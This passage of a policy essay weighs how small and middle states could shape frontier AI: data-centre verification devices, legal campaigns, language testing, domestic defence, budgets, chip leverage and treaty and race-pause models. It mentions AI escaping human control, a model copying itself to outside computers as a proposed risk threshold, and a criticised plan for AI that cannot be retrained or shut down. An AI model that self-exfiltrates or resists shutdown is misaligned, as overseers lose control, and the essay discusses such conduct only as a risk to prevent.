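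3. The owner keeps the full records, which never leave the building.
4. The inspectors later choose a few records at random, and the owner feeds them into an isolated computer.
5. That computer checks the records against the codes, repeats the calculations and reports only whether they followed the rules.

Random checks make this practical. If a fraction *p* of the work breaks the rules and inspectors check *n* pieces, the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one piece in a thousand breaks the rules, 3,000 checks have a 95 percent chance of catching a violation. This number of checks does not grow with the size of the data centre. The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every violation in the work they check.

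False alarms are a harder problem. If the system wrongly flagged one honest calculation in a thousand, each audit of 3,000 checks would produce about three false accusations. Cankaya warns that an agreement would collapse if governments treated every alarm as cheating, and that if they ignored the alarms, a real cheater could blame a malfunction.

Cankaya also wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. For $10 billion worth of machines, that means less than $1 billion, and ideally less than $100 million. The design is a working draft, and Cankaya asks readers to point out its mistakes.

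Few people work on this. Cankaya belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips, and the startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. Both accounts come from Amodo, so they are evidence of effort rather than success. Lawfare describes a related demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran software on data from several organisations without any organisation seeing another's data.

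About 40 people attended the first workshop on verifying AI treaties, held in Berkeley. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that the field lacks talent and money and that China has almost no researchers working on treaty verification. A small state on good terms with both China and the United States could invite engineers from the two countries to work on the problem together, much as Sweden brought seismologists together.

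The US government may soon support tools for pacing AI development too. Amodo reports that leading figures from the major AI developers asked it to do so in July 2026. American funding would make a small state's technical contribution less important, but the Chinese government might not trust a system designed only by Americans, so work done elsewhere would still be useful.

The comparison with nuclear tests has limits. Shock waves cross borders, so Norway could record Soviet explosions without Soviet consent. Outsiders can see how much electricity a data centre uses, but not what it is calculating. Cankaya's devices must go inside the building, so the owner and its government would have to agree.

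*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes other differences between inspecting chemical weapons and inspecting AI. Sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The rules for inspecting chemical weapons have hardly changed since 1997, but AI changes so quickly that inspectors would need new procedures every year or two. Arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier labs may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

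Inspectors would also need to know what to look for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses training compute as a stand-in for danger. But Anthropic's Kaplan disclosed that some Claude models advanced the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, so a treaty based on a single high compute threshold could miss dangerous models. Cankaya's design avoids this problem by recording individual calculations, but it requires much more intrusive equipment.

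A small state could offer one of its own data centres for testing ways to verify AI commitments, and publish every failure. Norway has done something similar with nuclear weapons. Dahlman describes how it worked with Britain for several years on ways to confirm that a country had dismantled a warhead without revealing how the warhead worked. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues for Australia as a verifier of AI commitments. The countries behind the September Call for Control could set up a group of experts now, without waiting for the international institution that the Call proposes.

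Most of the benefit depends on a treaty that may never come. Even without one, the money would not be entirely wasted, because the same tools could let a hospital check that a foreign cloud company is running the model it promised.

### What small islands won with a number and a court case

In 2009, small island states demanded that governments limit global warming to 1.5°C, when large emitters would accept only 2°C. They repeated the demand at later summits, and in 2015 Tony de Brum, foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, assembled a coalition of rich and poor countries to support it. The Paris Agreement commits governments to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. In return, the islands had to accept a decision that the agreement's article on climate damage gives no basis for liability or compensation.

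The 1.5°C goal changed what scientists studied and what governments had to defend. In Paris, governments asked the UN's climate panel for a report on 1.5°C, and in 2018 the panel concluded that meeting the goal would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 percent between 2010 and 2030. But emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2024, and that year was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times.

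Vanuatu, a Pacific state of about 300,000 people, got the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice in March 2023 what duties governments have to protect the climate. Law students at the University of the South Pacific had the idea in 2019, and Vanuatu's government found more than 130 co-sponsors for the resolution. No country can veto such a request, and the court can answer it without the consent of the countries it concerns.

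In July 2025 the judges found unanimously that every state has a legal duty to try to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies, even if it has left the climate treaties. A state that fails in this duty may have to stop what it is doing and pay compensation. The opinion is not binding, and the court did not order anyone to cut emissions. But the opinion strengthens claims in other courts, and it revived the question of compensation that the islands had to give up in Paris.

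The duty to prevent serious harm to other countries is not specific to climate. A small state could ask the same court whether this duty requires the United States and China to regulate frontier labs. This would cost little more than lawyers and diplomats, and nobody could veto it. However, in the climate case the judges could rely on treaties and on scientific reports that governments had approved, and neither exists for AI. On AI, they might give a vague answer, which the labs' governments could cite as permission. Vanuatu's case also took six years from the students' idea to the opinion, so a campaign that began in 2027 might end in 2033.

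AI campaigners also lack one advantage of the 1.5°C goal, because the September Call contains nothing that outsiders can measure. Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, quotes the Norwegian professor Morten Goodwin, who thinks the Call has no real power. The islands' demand had no power in 2009 either, but anyone could check temperature records to see whether the world was meeting it.

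A small state could draft the risk thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul and never produced. For example, a threshold might require a developer to stop if a model copied itself to an outside computer in more than one of 100 supervised trials. Large countries might reject that number, but they would have to propose another or explain why they didn't want one.

### Research and tests that the labs neglect

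Research could do more good than anything else a small state funds, because a safety method that one university publishes can help every lab, but it could also achieve nothing. A small state can't outbid the labs for their engineers, but it can pay mathematicians and doctoral students at its own universities. If each cost $100,000 a year, $5 million a year would support 50 people. They should work on problems that bring the labs no profit, such as verification. The government would also gain local experts who could tell ministers when a company's claims were wrong.

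Language tests are cheaper and more likely to find something. The Network's joint tests showed that safeguards work less well in some languages than in others. Teigland (2026) argues in *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller*, from the Norwegian Language Council, that the Nordic countries are a small market for the technology giants, whose interests do not always match theirs. She proposes that the Nordic countries build their own language models. Testing other developers' models in Norwegian or Icelandic would cost far less, and the new Nordic-Baltic AI centre could organise it.

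Suppose a team tests each model with 2,000 prompts, and a native speaker spends ten minutes checking each answer. The checking takes about 333 hours and costs $20,000 at $60 an hour. Testing twenty models a year would cost $400,000. The results would also protect people in other countries.

Anyone who can use a released model can test it. Testing a model before release requires the lab's agreement, and the White House temporarily blocked such testing even for Britain. A small country can also learn from a larger institute. In their November statement, Britain and Norway agreed to explore sharing testing methods between the British institute and AI Norway, Norway's national AI body. The UK government notes that the statement creates no legal obligations.

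Developers should find gaps in one language fairly easy to fix, because they already have the safeguards in English. The testers could publish the number of failures immediately and the details after developers have fixed them.

### Protection at home

Little Atlantis could stop buying defence because Big Atlantis's forces protected both countries. A state can't free-ride in this way on protection at home. The United States doesn't patch hospital computers in Oslo or stock the wards with masks. If the Norwegian government doesn't pay for these measures, its citizens go without, and if it does, they get most of the benefit.

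A hypothetical country of five million faces a 1 percent chance each year of an epidemic, natural or deliberate, that would kill 5,000 people. Early detection and a stock of protective equipment would prevent a fifth of those deaths, saving an average of ten lives a year. If the country values a life at $10 million, that is worth $100 million a year. A $10 million programme would be an excellent investment, and it would still pay for itself if the country valued a life at only $2 million.

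Norway seems to be moving in this direction. In *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*, Urke (2026) reports that the Norwegian government is writing an AI safety strategy while researchers warn of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. Domestic protection helps against both. Hospitals, power companies and water utilities need better security, reliable backups, and staff who can work without a network. To defend against biological attacks, a country needs laboratories that can identify a new pathogen quickly and a law that makes DNA suppliers check their orders.

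Much of this also protects other countries. An outbreak that doctors stop early does not spread abroad, and a DNA supplier that refuses a terrorist's order protects everyone. In 2017 a computer worm disrupted English hospitals, and a single young researcher found the switch that stopped it, according to Chatham House.

A duty to report AI incidents costs very little, yet many countries have none. Hospitals, banks, power companies and AI developers with customers in the country would have to report serious failures or attacks involving AI. The government would need an office that answers at any hour, since OpenAI's warning to Australia went unread for almost 36 hours. According to Teige (2026), in *Finland's AI Safety Push*, Finland joined a pledge in Paris in November to share warnings about serious incidents. It will have more to share if someone in the country has a duty to collect them.

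A crisis plan should specify who can order a data centre to disconnect, how hospitals would run without outside services, and whom to call abroad. Nordic and Baltic ministers agreed in November that their region depends too heavily on a few digital providers, and Nordic Defence Sector reports that they want to cooperate on cloud connections and undersea cable security. Such measures would also help if a foreign government cut off AI services.

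Even to protect itself, a small state depends partly on others. Chatham House pointed out in June that most governments had no access to the strongest cyber models, which could have helped them find their own weaknesses. A small state can still fix the weaknesses it knows about.

Domestic protection can't prevent an AI system in another country from escaping human control. It may slow such a system down, for example if officials can quickly shut off servers it is using, but a system that could outwit the best defenders would probably find another way. Domestic protection also can't prevent a war between nuclear powers. Food reserves would help for some months after such a war, but failed harvests could last for years.

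A government that cares only about its own citizens would therefore buy a good deal of protection and might stop there. That would adequately protect the country against the risks it can defend against itself, but would do little about those that no country can defend against alone. Anton Leicht, who doubts that middle powers should try to influence developers at all, would probably support spending on protection but question efforts to reduce the shared risks.

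### A place for rivals to meet

Chatham House suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as good places for private channels between governments in an AI-related cyber crisis. It is concerned that official talks between the United States and China could stall, as they did from 2024 until this year. Singapore has already brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research, according to the Astralis Foundation.

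The host needs a secure building, interpreters, technical staff and the trust of both sides. The first three might cost $1–2 million a year, and trust takes longer to build. Switzerland belongs to no military alliance. Norway is in NATO, and Singapore, though not a member, has close military ties to the United States. Those ties don't disqualify either country. Norway was already in NATO and operating an American-funded array in 1985, when it hosted 84 participants from 41 countries at a workshop on monitoring nuclear tests.

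Rivals may also need somewhere neutral to keep data. A centre in Stockholm analysed the results of the 1984 seismic test alongside Moscow and Washington, so neither superpower had to rely on the other's analysis. An AI agreement could use a similar centre for incident reports or for the codes from inspectors' devices.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found support for neutral inspectors in a database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. Under two-party treaties, states inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international body about ten times as often as two-party treaties did. A global treaty would therefore probably need neutral inspectors, but a US–China deal might not.

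If the rivals prefer to talk directly, the venue will go unused, so a small state should keep the cost low and choose staff who have other work to do. Hosting could still be very valuable in a single crisis, when officials who have never met need to work out whether an attack came from a government or from an AI system that nobody controls.

### A portfolio for five million people

A rich country of five million people might have $50 million a year to spend, or $10 a person. If it values a life at $10 million, the inequality used for the other examples implies that lowering the probability of human extinction by one in a million would justify the whole budget, counting only the benefit to its own people. It would be a mistake to spend the money on computing power. Nvidia has offered Britain $250 million of computing for safety research over five years, though nothing is agreed yet (Dina 2026,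 *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*). That offer equals the small country's whole budget each year, and it would not pay for any researchers.

| Item | Cost a year | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber and biological defence | $18 million | Pays off whatever other countries do |
| Incident office and crisis plans | $4 million | Cheap, and nobody else can do it |
| Verification research and a test site | $12 million | Few others work on it |
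| Testing unit, including language tests | $7 million | Gives ministers their own evidence |
| Safety research at universities | $5 million | Small chance of a large benefit |
| Law, diplomacy and hosting | $4 million | Could influence much larger countries |

Almost half the money goes to protection at home because it does not depend on anyone else's decisions. The defence item would give $10 million to biological protection and $8 million to cyber security. It would not pay for a large new laboratory like Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, which costs $134 million (Moon, 2026, *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*), more than two and a half years of the entire budget. A small country would do better to send scientists to the British lab.

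The verification team could employ 30 engineers at a full cost of $300,000 each a year and spend $3 million a year on equipment. It would be almost as large as the first workshop in the field. Whether this is a good use of money depends on guesses. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that, within ten years, the lack of trusted checks will be the only thing preventing an agreement between the rivals. Suppose also that the team has a 5 percent chance of supplying those checks, and that the agreement would lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point. The team would then have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. That chance is worth $500 million to the country's own citizens, and the team would cost $120 million over the ten years.

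If any one of those guesses is ten times too high, the benefit at home falls to $50 million, which is less than the team costs. The benefit to the world would still be about 1,600 times as large. A government that cares only about its own citizens could reasonably cut the team, but one that gives even a little weight to foreigners should keep it.

The testing unit would cost about as much as Singapore's institute. It should keep its own machines and downloaded copies of open-weight models because, as Brookings warns, foreign governments can restrict access, withdraw licences and pressure companies. The $4 million for law and diplomacy would pay for a small team to draft risk thresholds, the preparation of a question for the International Court of Justice, and a venue that the government could also use for other meetings.

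With only $5 million, the country should pay for the incident office, the language tests and two or three lawyers to work on thresholds, since none of this work needs a large staff. If the United States and China began serious negotiations, the government should move money from university research to the test site, since negotiators would need working equipment within months.

A poorer country of the same size should instead spend a smaller sum on disease surveillance and basic computer security, which save lives every year even if no AI catastrophe occurs, and use its vote and diplomats to support others' campaigns. If it values a life at $200,000, the $50 million would have to lower the probability of extinction by one in 20,000 for the domestic benefits to match the cost, which no programme of this size could plausibly do.

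## Can such states together change how frontier AI is built?

A group of states without frontier labs can probably change how the labs test and document their models, and the European Union may already be doing so. Stopping the labs from building something dangerous would be far harder, because the countries with the most to withhold would lose a great deal by withholding it, and the United States could punish or reward them one at a time.

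States that act together have more leverage over the labs, and they count more of the lives they save. Suppose ten countries each have 50 million people, value a life at $10 million, and would lose $100 million in trade by pressing the labs for safer practices. One country acting alone would lower the probability of human extinction by one in 10 million. That would save five of its own people on average, worth $50 million, so it wouldn't act. Ten countries have ten times the leverage, meaning things a lab or its government wants that a state can grant or withhold. Together they would lower the probability by one in a million, and each would save 50 of its own people on average, worth $500 million, for the same $100 million. The group would count 500 lives, a hundred times as many as one country acting alone.

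Climate treaties show the problem with joint efforts, which is that a country can leave and still benefit from what the others do. Suppose ten countries each spend $100 million on a joint effort to influence the labs, and each gains $500 million if all ten take part. If their leverage simply adds up, a country that leaves still gets $450 million in benefits from the other nine and saves its $100 million, so it ends up $50 million better off. Some leverage doesn't add up this way. If the labs could buy a vital part from any one of the ten, a single departure would ruin the effort. The country that left would lose $500 million to save $100 million, so it should stay unless Washington offers it more than $400 million to leave.

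### What these states could withhold

| Leverage | Main holders | Cost of using it | How Washington could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines and components | Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Lost exports and, for Taiwan, perhaps its security | Withhold American parts, arms or protection |
| Access to customers | Mainly the EU | Local companies lose the best models | Tariffs, or pressure to relax the rules |
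| Sites for data centres | Emirates, Norway, Australia | Lost investment | Refuse to license the chips |

Chips give these states the most power over the labs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI processors need, and Taiwan manufactures the processors. The nonprofit MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access could stop the development of superintelligence without worldwide agreement. (Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work.)

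A refusal to sell would work slowly, though. The labs would keep the chips they already have and go on improving their models with better algorithms. Washington could also retaliate severely. ASML's machines contain American-made light sources. Taiwan, which makes the chips, relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese attack, so it has perhaps the least freedom to withhold them.

A country can refuse permission for data centres or attach conditions to it. But if a lab had 20 percent of its computing abroad and one host had a quarter of that, the host could remove only 5 percent of the lab's total, and the lab could move that computing to a more welcoming country. Hosting also doesn't guarantee a country's own access. The American order of June 2026 covered foreign users wherever they were, so a data centre in Abu Dhabi or Oslo would not have protected its host's access.

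### Do European rules change the models or only the paperwork?

Companies sometimes follow European rules everywhere because one product is cheaper to make than two, and other governments sometimes copy the rules. People call both the Brussels effect. Few governments have copied the EU's AI rules. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds that Peru stands out among the few imitators, and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. The EU's influence on frontier models therefore depends mostly on whether companies follow its rules outside Europe. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, weighs the Brussels effect against another theory, in which the AI Act is one approach among several and regulators learn from each other.

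In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) argues that Europe's influence will come more from convenience than from prohibitions. Developers of the most capable models must describe their tests to the AI Office. If the office asked for a standard summary of the version tested, the testers' access, their methods and the hazards they looked for, a regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could use the same document, and a lab would prepare one package instead of five. Christoph wanted the office to publish a template for this summary before enforcement began in August 2026, but cautioned that countries with their own AI industries might prefer their own system even if it cost more.

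By April Christoph was more doubtful. Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, spread because companies had to rebuild the systems that handled personal data, and then had no reason to run weaker ones elsewhere. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to European customers. Running two tiers of paperwork costs little compared with building the model. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because the rules may eventually require changes to the model itself, but only if the EU specifies those changes early enough.

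Iradukunda (2025) had already argued the opposite of Christoph, and Schwab and colleagues contrast the two arguments. Iradukunda reasons that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model rather than the products built on it, and that a separate version of the model for each market would be expensive, so companies that sign the Code will use it as their baseline worldwide.

Whether these states can together change how frontier AI is built probably depends on which duty they impose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model costs $500 million and writing its European documentation costs $2 million. A lab that had to remove dangerous biology from the training data would not spend another $500 million on a second version for Americans, so everyone would get the safer model. Testing before release works the same way, because any flaw found for the EU's AI Office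 would be in the same model that everyone uses. But a filter that blocks dangerous requests usually runs alongside the model, so a company could switch it off outside Europe at little cost, and it could just as easily limit the documentation to Europe.

Evidence about behaviour is still limited. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), in AI Frontiers, predicted that the Code would move frontier companies towards safer practices, but it came out before the rules applied. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found few explicit references to the Act. Most stated who was responsible for compliance, not how anyone had achieved it. This suggests the law has limited reach among people who share models openly, but it is little evidence about the frontier labs. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) adds that many of the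 issues that matter most to providers remain unclear.

Europe's remaining option is to ban a model from its market. This would immediately hurt European companies, and a lab could choose to lose its European sales rather than change how it trains. No lab has yet had to choose, because the Commission has not ordered any model off the market.

### A treaty without the superpowers

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have proposed that middle powers use their combined weight to stop anyone from building superintelligence. A country that cannot compete in the race could ally itself with a superpower and hope that the superpower will respect its independence after gaining overwhelming power, a strategy they call the "Vassal's Wager". The wager can fail even if the superpower intends to keep its word, because the superpower could lose control of its own AI, and the ally has almost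 no influence over whether that happens.

One proposal is a binding agreement that could begin without the United States or China. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop importing AI services from them. As a country moved further into prohibited research, the penalties would grow from tighter export controls to sanctions, and finally to economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. They would agree on the penalties in advance and impose them together, so that no member faced retaliation alone. A superpower could end the pressure by accepting the same limits and letting others verify its compliance.

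The agreement would take effect only when its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. This protects early signatories, who might otherwise anger Washington before the group was large enough to matter. Rich countries would find the population condition harder to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce about 30 percent of world output but have only about 9 percent of its people, so the plan needs India or several other populous countries. The EU and India alone would just pass both thresholds.

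The proposal relies on each new member making it more expensive for other countries to stay out. A superpower might also join to isolate its rival. But the proposal's designers admit that even complete economic isolation might not deter a government that believes superintelligence is close. A government that expects total victory can accept enormous temporary losses, so trade penalties would be weakest when they mattered most. The designers therefore want governments to act early, before most of them believe there is anything to stop. Early members would lose exports and have worse access to AI models, whereas a climate club's tariffs earn its members money.

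### Leicht's case against it

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht praises the proposal for being honest about what outside pressure on the labs would require, but thinks governments would never agree to it. The proposal gives them no way to back out, and the first to leave could expect a large reward. In the ten-country example, $400 million was enough to get a member to leave. Washington could offer many times that through lower tariffs or an arms deal, and would need to persuade only one essential supplier.

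Leicht also expects the United States to retaliate against much milder measures. He argues that the EU's privacy law succeeded because technocrats settled it before politicians were paying attention, and that politicians now pay attention to AI. If a European rule became a real burden, he thinks the developer would ask the US government to intervene. He expects little from international texts either. He doubts that most powerful decision-makers on AI have even heard of the campaign for "red lines" at the United Nations, and he expects no American government, Democratic or Republican, to let foreigners decide how its companies build AI.

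He also thinks these efforts harm the cause of AI safety. Its American supporters already have to deny that they want to import European regulation. By announcing that they meant to use foreign laws and treaties to constrain American labs, campaigners made any such treaty harder to get. At home, a movement that asks a country to spend its scarce influence for the good of the world loses the trust of ministers, who answer to their own voters. It then has less say on matters where it could help, such as protection against misuse. The movement also has few people and little money to spare.

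Leicht thinks safety campaigners should work on national AI strategies instead. He worries that criminals will target rich but poorly defended countries, that American labs will take income that local workers used to earn, and that governments that feel desperate will start wars or cut off chip supplies. He calls the last of these "economically suicidal" but doesn't rule it out.

The point about defection is hard to answer because joint penalties spread the retaliation among members but don't remove the reward for leaving. The best available answer is to ask for things that no member would gain much by abandoning, such as common tests and incident reports, but these fall far short of stopping a training run.

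Several events have gone better than Leicht's argument about retaliation would suggest. Australia announced a regulator for American labs, twenty countries and the European Commission launched the Call for Control without Washington, and the White House reportedly restored British access to unreleased models within weeks. But Leicht's prediction is about rules that hurt labs, and none of these measures has yet stopped a lab from doing something it wanted to do.

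The claim that foreign pressure discredits safety in America is plausible, but Leicht offers no measurement of it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) cites a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition and employs two of the paper's seven authors. Even so, if the real figure is close to 64 percent, foreign governments that ask for the same thing are taking what may be the popular side in an American debate.

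His objection about national interest depends on what the money buys. A country that joins a campaign with almost no chance of success does sacrifice its own interests, as the inequality shows when d is tiny. But if the ten countries could lower the probability of extinction by one in a million, each would gain five times what it spent, even if it counted no foreign lives. Schwab and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that middle powers cannot individually write treaties that constrain frontier labs, but can build the machinery such treaties would need.

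### Buying a place instead of blocking the road

Other proposals assume that the labs will succeed. The newsletter of Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out a plan for Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help the United States stay ahead of China and insist on a reward. They would first secure access to frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. To get it, they could host data centres, use American AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive, and buy large stakes in the labs. If Washington refused, they would have to be willing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Forethought concedes that this is far outside what governments now discuss.

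Access to AI might be enough for countries without frontier labs to share in its economic gains. Forethought reasons that AI becomes valuable only when combined with factories, workers, expertise and customers, most of which are outside the United States. If competition between labs also drove down the price of AI, much of the income from it would go to other countries.

The plan's other stage, in case that hope fails, is to have the superintelligence refuse to help the United States attack or dominate other countries. The Americans could still get rich, so in Forethought's optimistic version they give up little they want. But the promise would bind them only if they could not retrain the system, replace it or shut it down, which would mean giving an AI permanent power over the American military. Forethought admits that this might look insane to Americans. Checking the promise would also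 be much harder than inspecting a training run, because inspectors would have to judge who would win if the government and its AI fought.

A system that nobody can shut down is close to what catastrophic AI risk means. If its training went slightly wrong, a safeguard meant to prevent American domination would cause a loss of control. Gentler versions of the idea avoid this problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines ways the United States could reassure other countries, including writing respect for sovereignty into models' published specifications, using hardware that prevents AI from having certain capabilities, and changing war powers. Forethought similarly suggests that middle powers start now by asking to see the specifications of the models the US government uses.

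Leicht has described the most expensive alternative, in which allied democracies build their own frontier model. He told Tom Reed in June that it would cost something like $500 billion over four years. He expects that to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so waiting two years would bring it to about $900 billion. At the initial estimate, the project would cost $125 billion a year, or about 0.4 percent of the roughly $33 trillion that the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together produce annually.

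Money is a smaller problem than dependence on the United States. The project would need roughly 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and probably American coding agents to help write the software, and Washington could block access to both. Leicht says the United States could also retaliate in unrelated areas, such as tariffs or support for Ukraine. He thinks the project probably won't happen, and prefers that middle powers make themselves indispensable to the American supply chain.

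None of these plans lowers the chance that a lab loses control of its model. An allied model would let its owners regulate at least one frontier lab, but it would also add another competitor to the race.

### When a pause would suit the racers

Outside pressure would matter less if the United States and China each had a reason of their own to stop. Roussel and colleagues use game theory to study when they would. In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control, which reduces both states' payoffs by C. If C is 3, losing control is three times as bad as winning safely is good.

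Suppose the two are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and C is 3. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of eventually winning safely, worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent. But a win by racing is worth only 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40, so racing is worth about 0.33, less than the 0.5 from pausing. If C were 1, racing would be worth 0.57, and both would be tempted to race.

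The general condition for pausing when the rival also pauses is:

C ≥ W × (1 − P) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) ÷ (1 − s) − 1

The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable rivals. P is the state's chance of winning if both act alike, s (0.85) is the chance that a racer keeps control, and σ measures the technological uncertainty that makes the outcome harder to predict.

| Situation | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
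|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Much smaller advantage (W = 0.4) | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| Winner takes all, with twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the top row, both states race if C is below 1.6. If C is above 8.9, both pause regardless of what the other does. Between those values, each wants to pause only if the other does, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of trust. They note that *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the whole race this way.

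A joint pause is harder to reach when one country is ahead. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time, it pauses once C exceeds 1.4, even if its rival keeps racing. The country behind keeps racing until C reaches 3.6, because it has little to lose by gambling. So the losing state, which at present seems to be China, needs the most reassurance. By this logic, Forethought's plan to help the United States pull further ahead would make a joint pause even harder.

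Only two states play this game, and each acts once. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a pause, which is a reason not to build an allied frontier model. But states outside the game can still affect its parameters.

Such states can influence what other governments believe about the risk. A government that thought racing carried a 15 percent risk of losing control would need a C of 1.6 before it agreed to a joint pause, but at 5 percent it would need a C of 2.9. Test results from an institute that sells no models could change such an estimate if officials in Washington and Beijing read them. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments already see the danger as growing, and cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, the Bletchley Declaration and the new institutes. Their official examples stop in 2024, though. President Trump revoked the order in January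 2025, and American interest in AI risk fell until the alarms of 2026, so the trend is less steady than they suggest.

Outside states can also help rivals trust each other to pause. With equal rivals and W at 1, a state that puts C at 2 should pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival will too. The threshold falls to 48 percent when C is 3 and to 20 percent when C is 5. Better ways to check data centres would raise each side's confidence that the other will pause, and evidence that increases fear of losing control would lower the confidence each side needs, so work on verification and work on evidence reinforce each other.

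The winner's advantage, W, may be the most promising term to change, because cutting it from 1 to 0.7 halves the cost at which a joint pause makes sense. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Trump as declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies a belief that W is close to 1. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. A lead would be worth less if the winner still depended on European, Japanese and Korean factories to turn its inventions into goods. Promises of restraint also lower W, but only if they protect the rival, since an American AI's refusal to attack Britain would not reassure China.

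### Through Washington and Beijing

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²², limits far below the current frontier. Mistral's Large 4 probably took more than ten times the permitted amount, so the company could not train another model on that scale. People could keep using today's AI. Anyone who owned more than 16 advanced chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

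This plan gives outside states a different kind of leverage because the superpowers could not enforce it alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US–China deal without enforcement elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years. Inspectors would need access to chips in the Emirates, France and Japan, and those governments could ask for something in return, such as seats on the executive council, which would initially include only the United States and China. They would have reason to bargain, since MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists sanctions among the steps members could take against a state that tried to build superintelligence.

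The two governments have begun to talk, though about much less than this. Axios reported in September that they had agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said that AI should remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found that no written statement after the talks included this.

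Talks between two rivals can move faster than a coalition of twenty, but they can stop without warning, as they did in 2024, and they need not consider anyone else's safety. A coalition of middle powers might give the rivals a reason to keep talking, particularly if it offered inspection tools that both trusted. It might also push the two apart if it favoured one of them, as Forethought's plan does.

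Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement on AI, a plan that Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) discusses. The G20 includes the US and China, the two countries with frontier labs, both of which were missing from the September Call for Control. It also includes India, Brazil and the EU. The host sets the agenda, so Britain can make sure that leaders discuss loss of control. But the G20 works by consensus, so the US or China could block any sentence it disliked, and the group's statements are not binding.

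Britain will therefore have to choose between a strong agreement that fails and a weak one that everyone signs. A common form for reporting serious AI incidents might avoid that choice. The United States and China already have a channel for such reports, EU law requires them, and Australia plans to. Countries could adopt the form without slowing their own labs, and states without labs would learn sooner when a lab elsewhere had lost control of an AI system.
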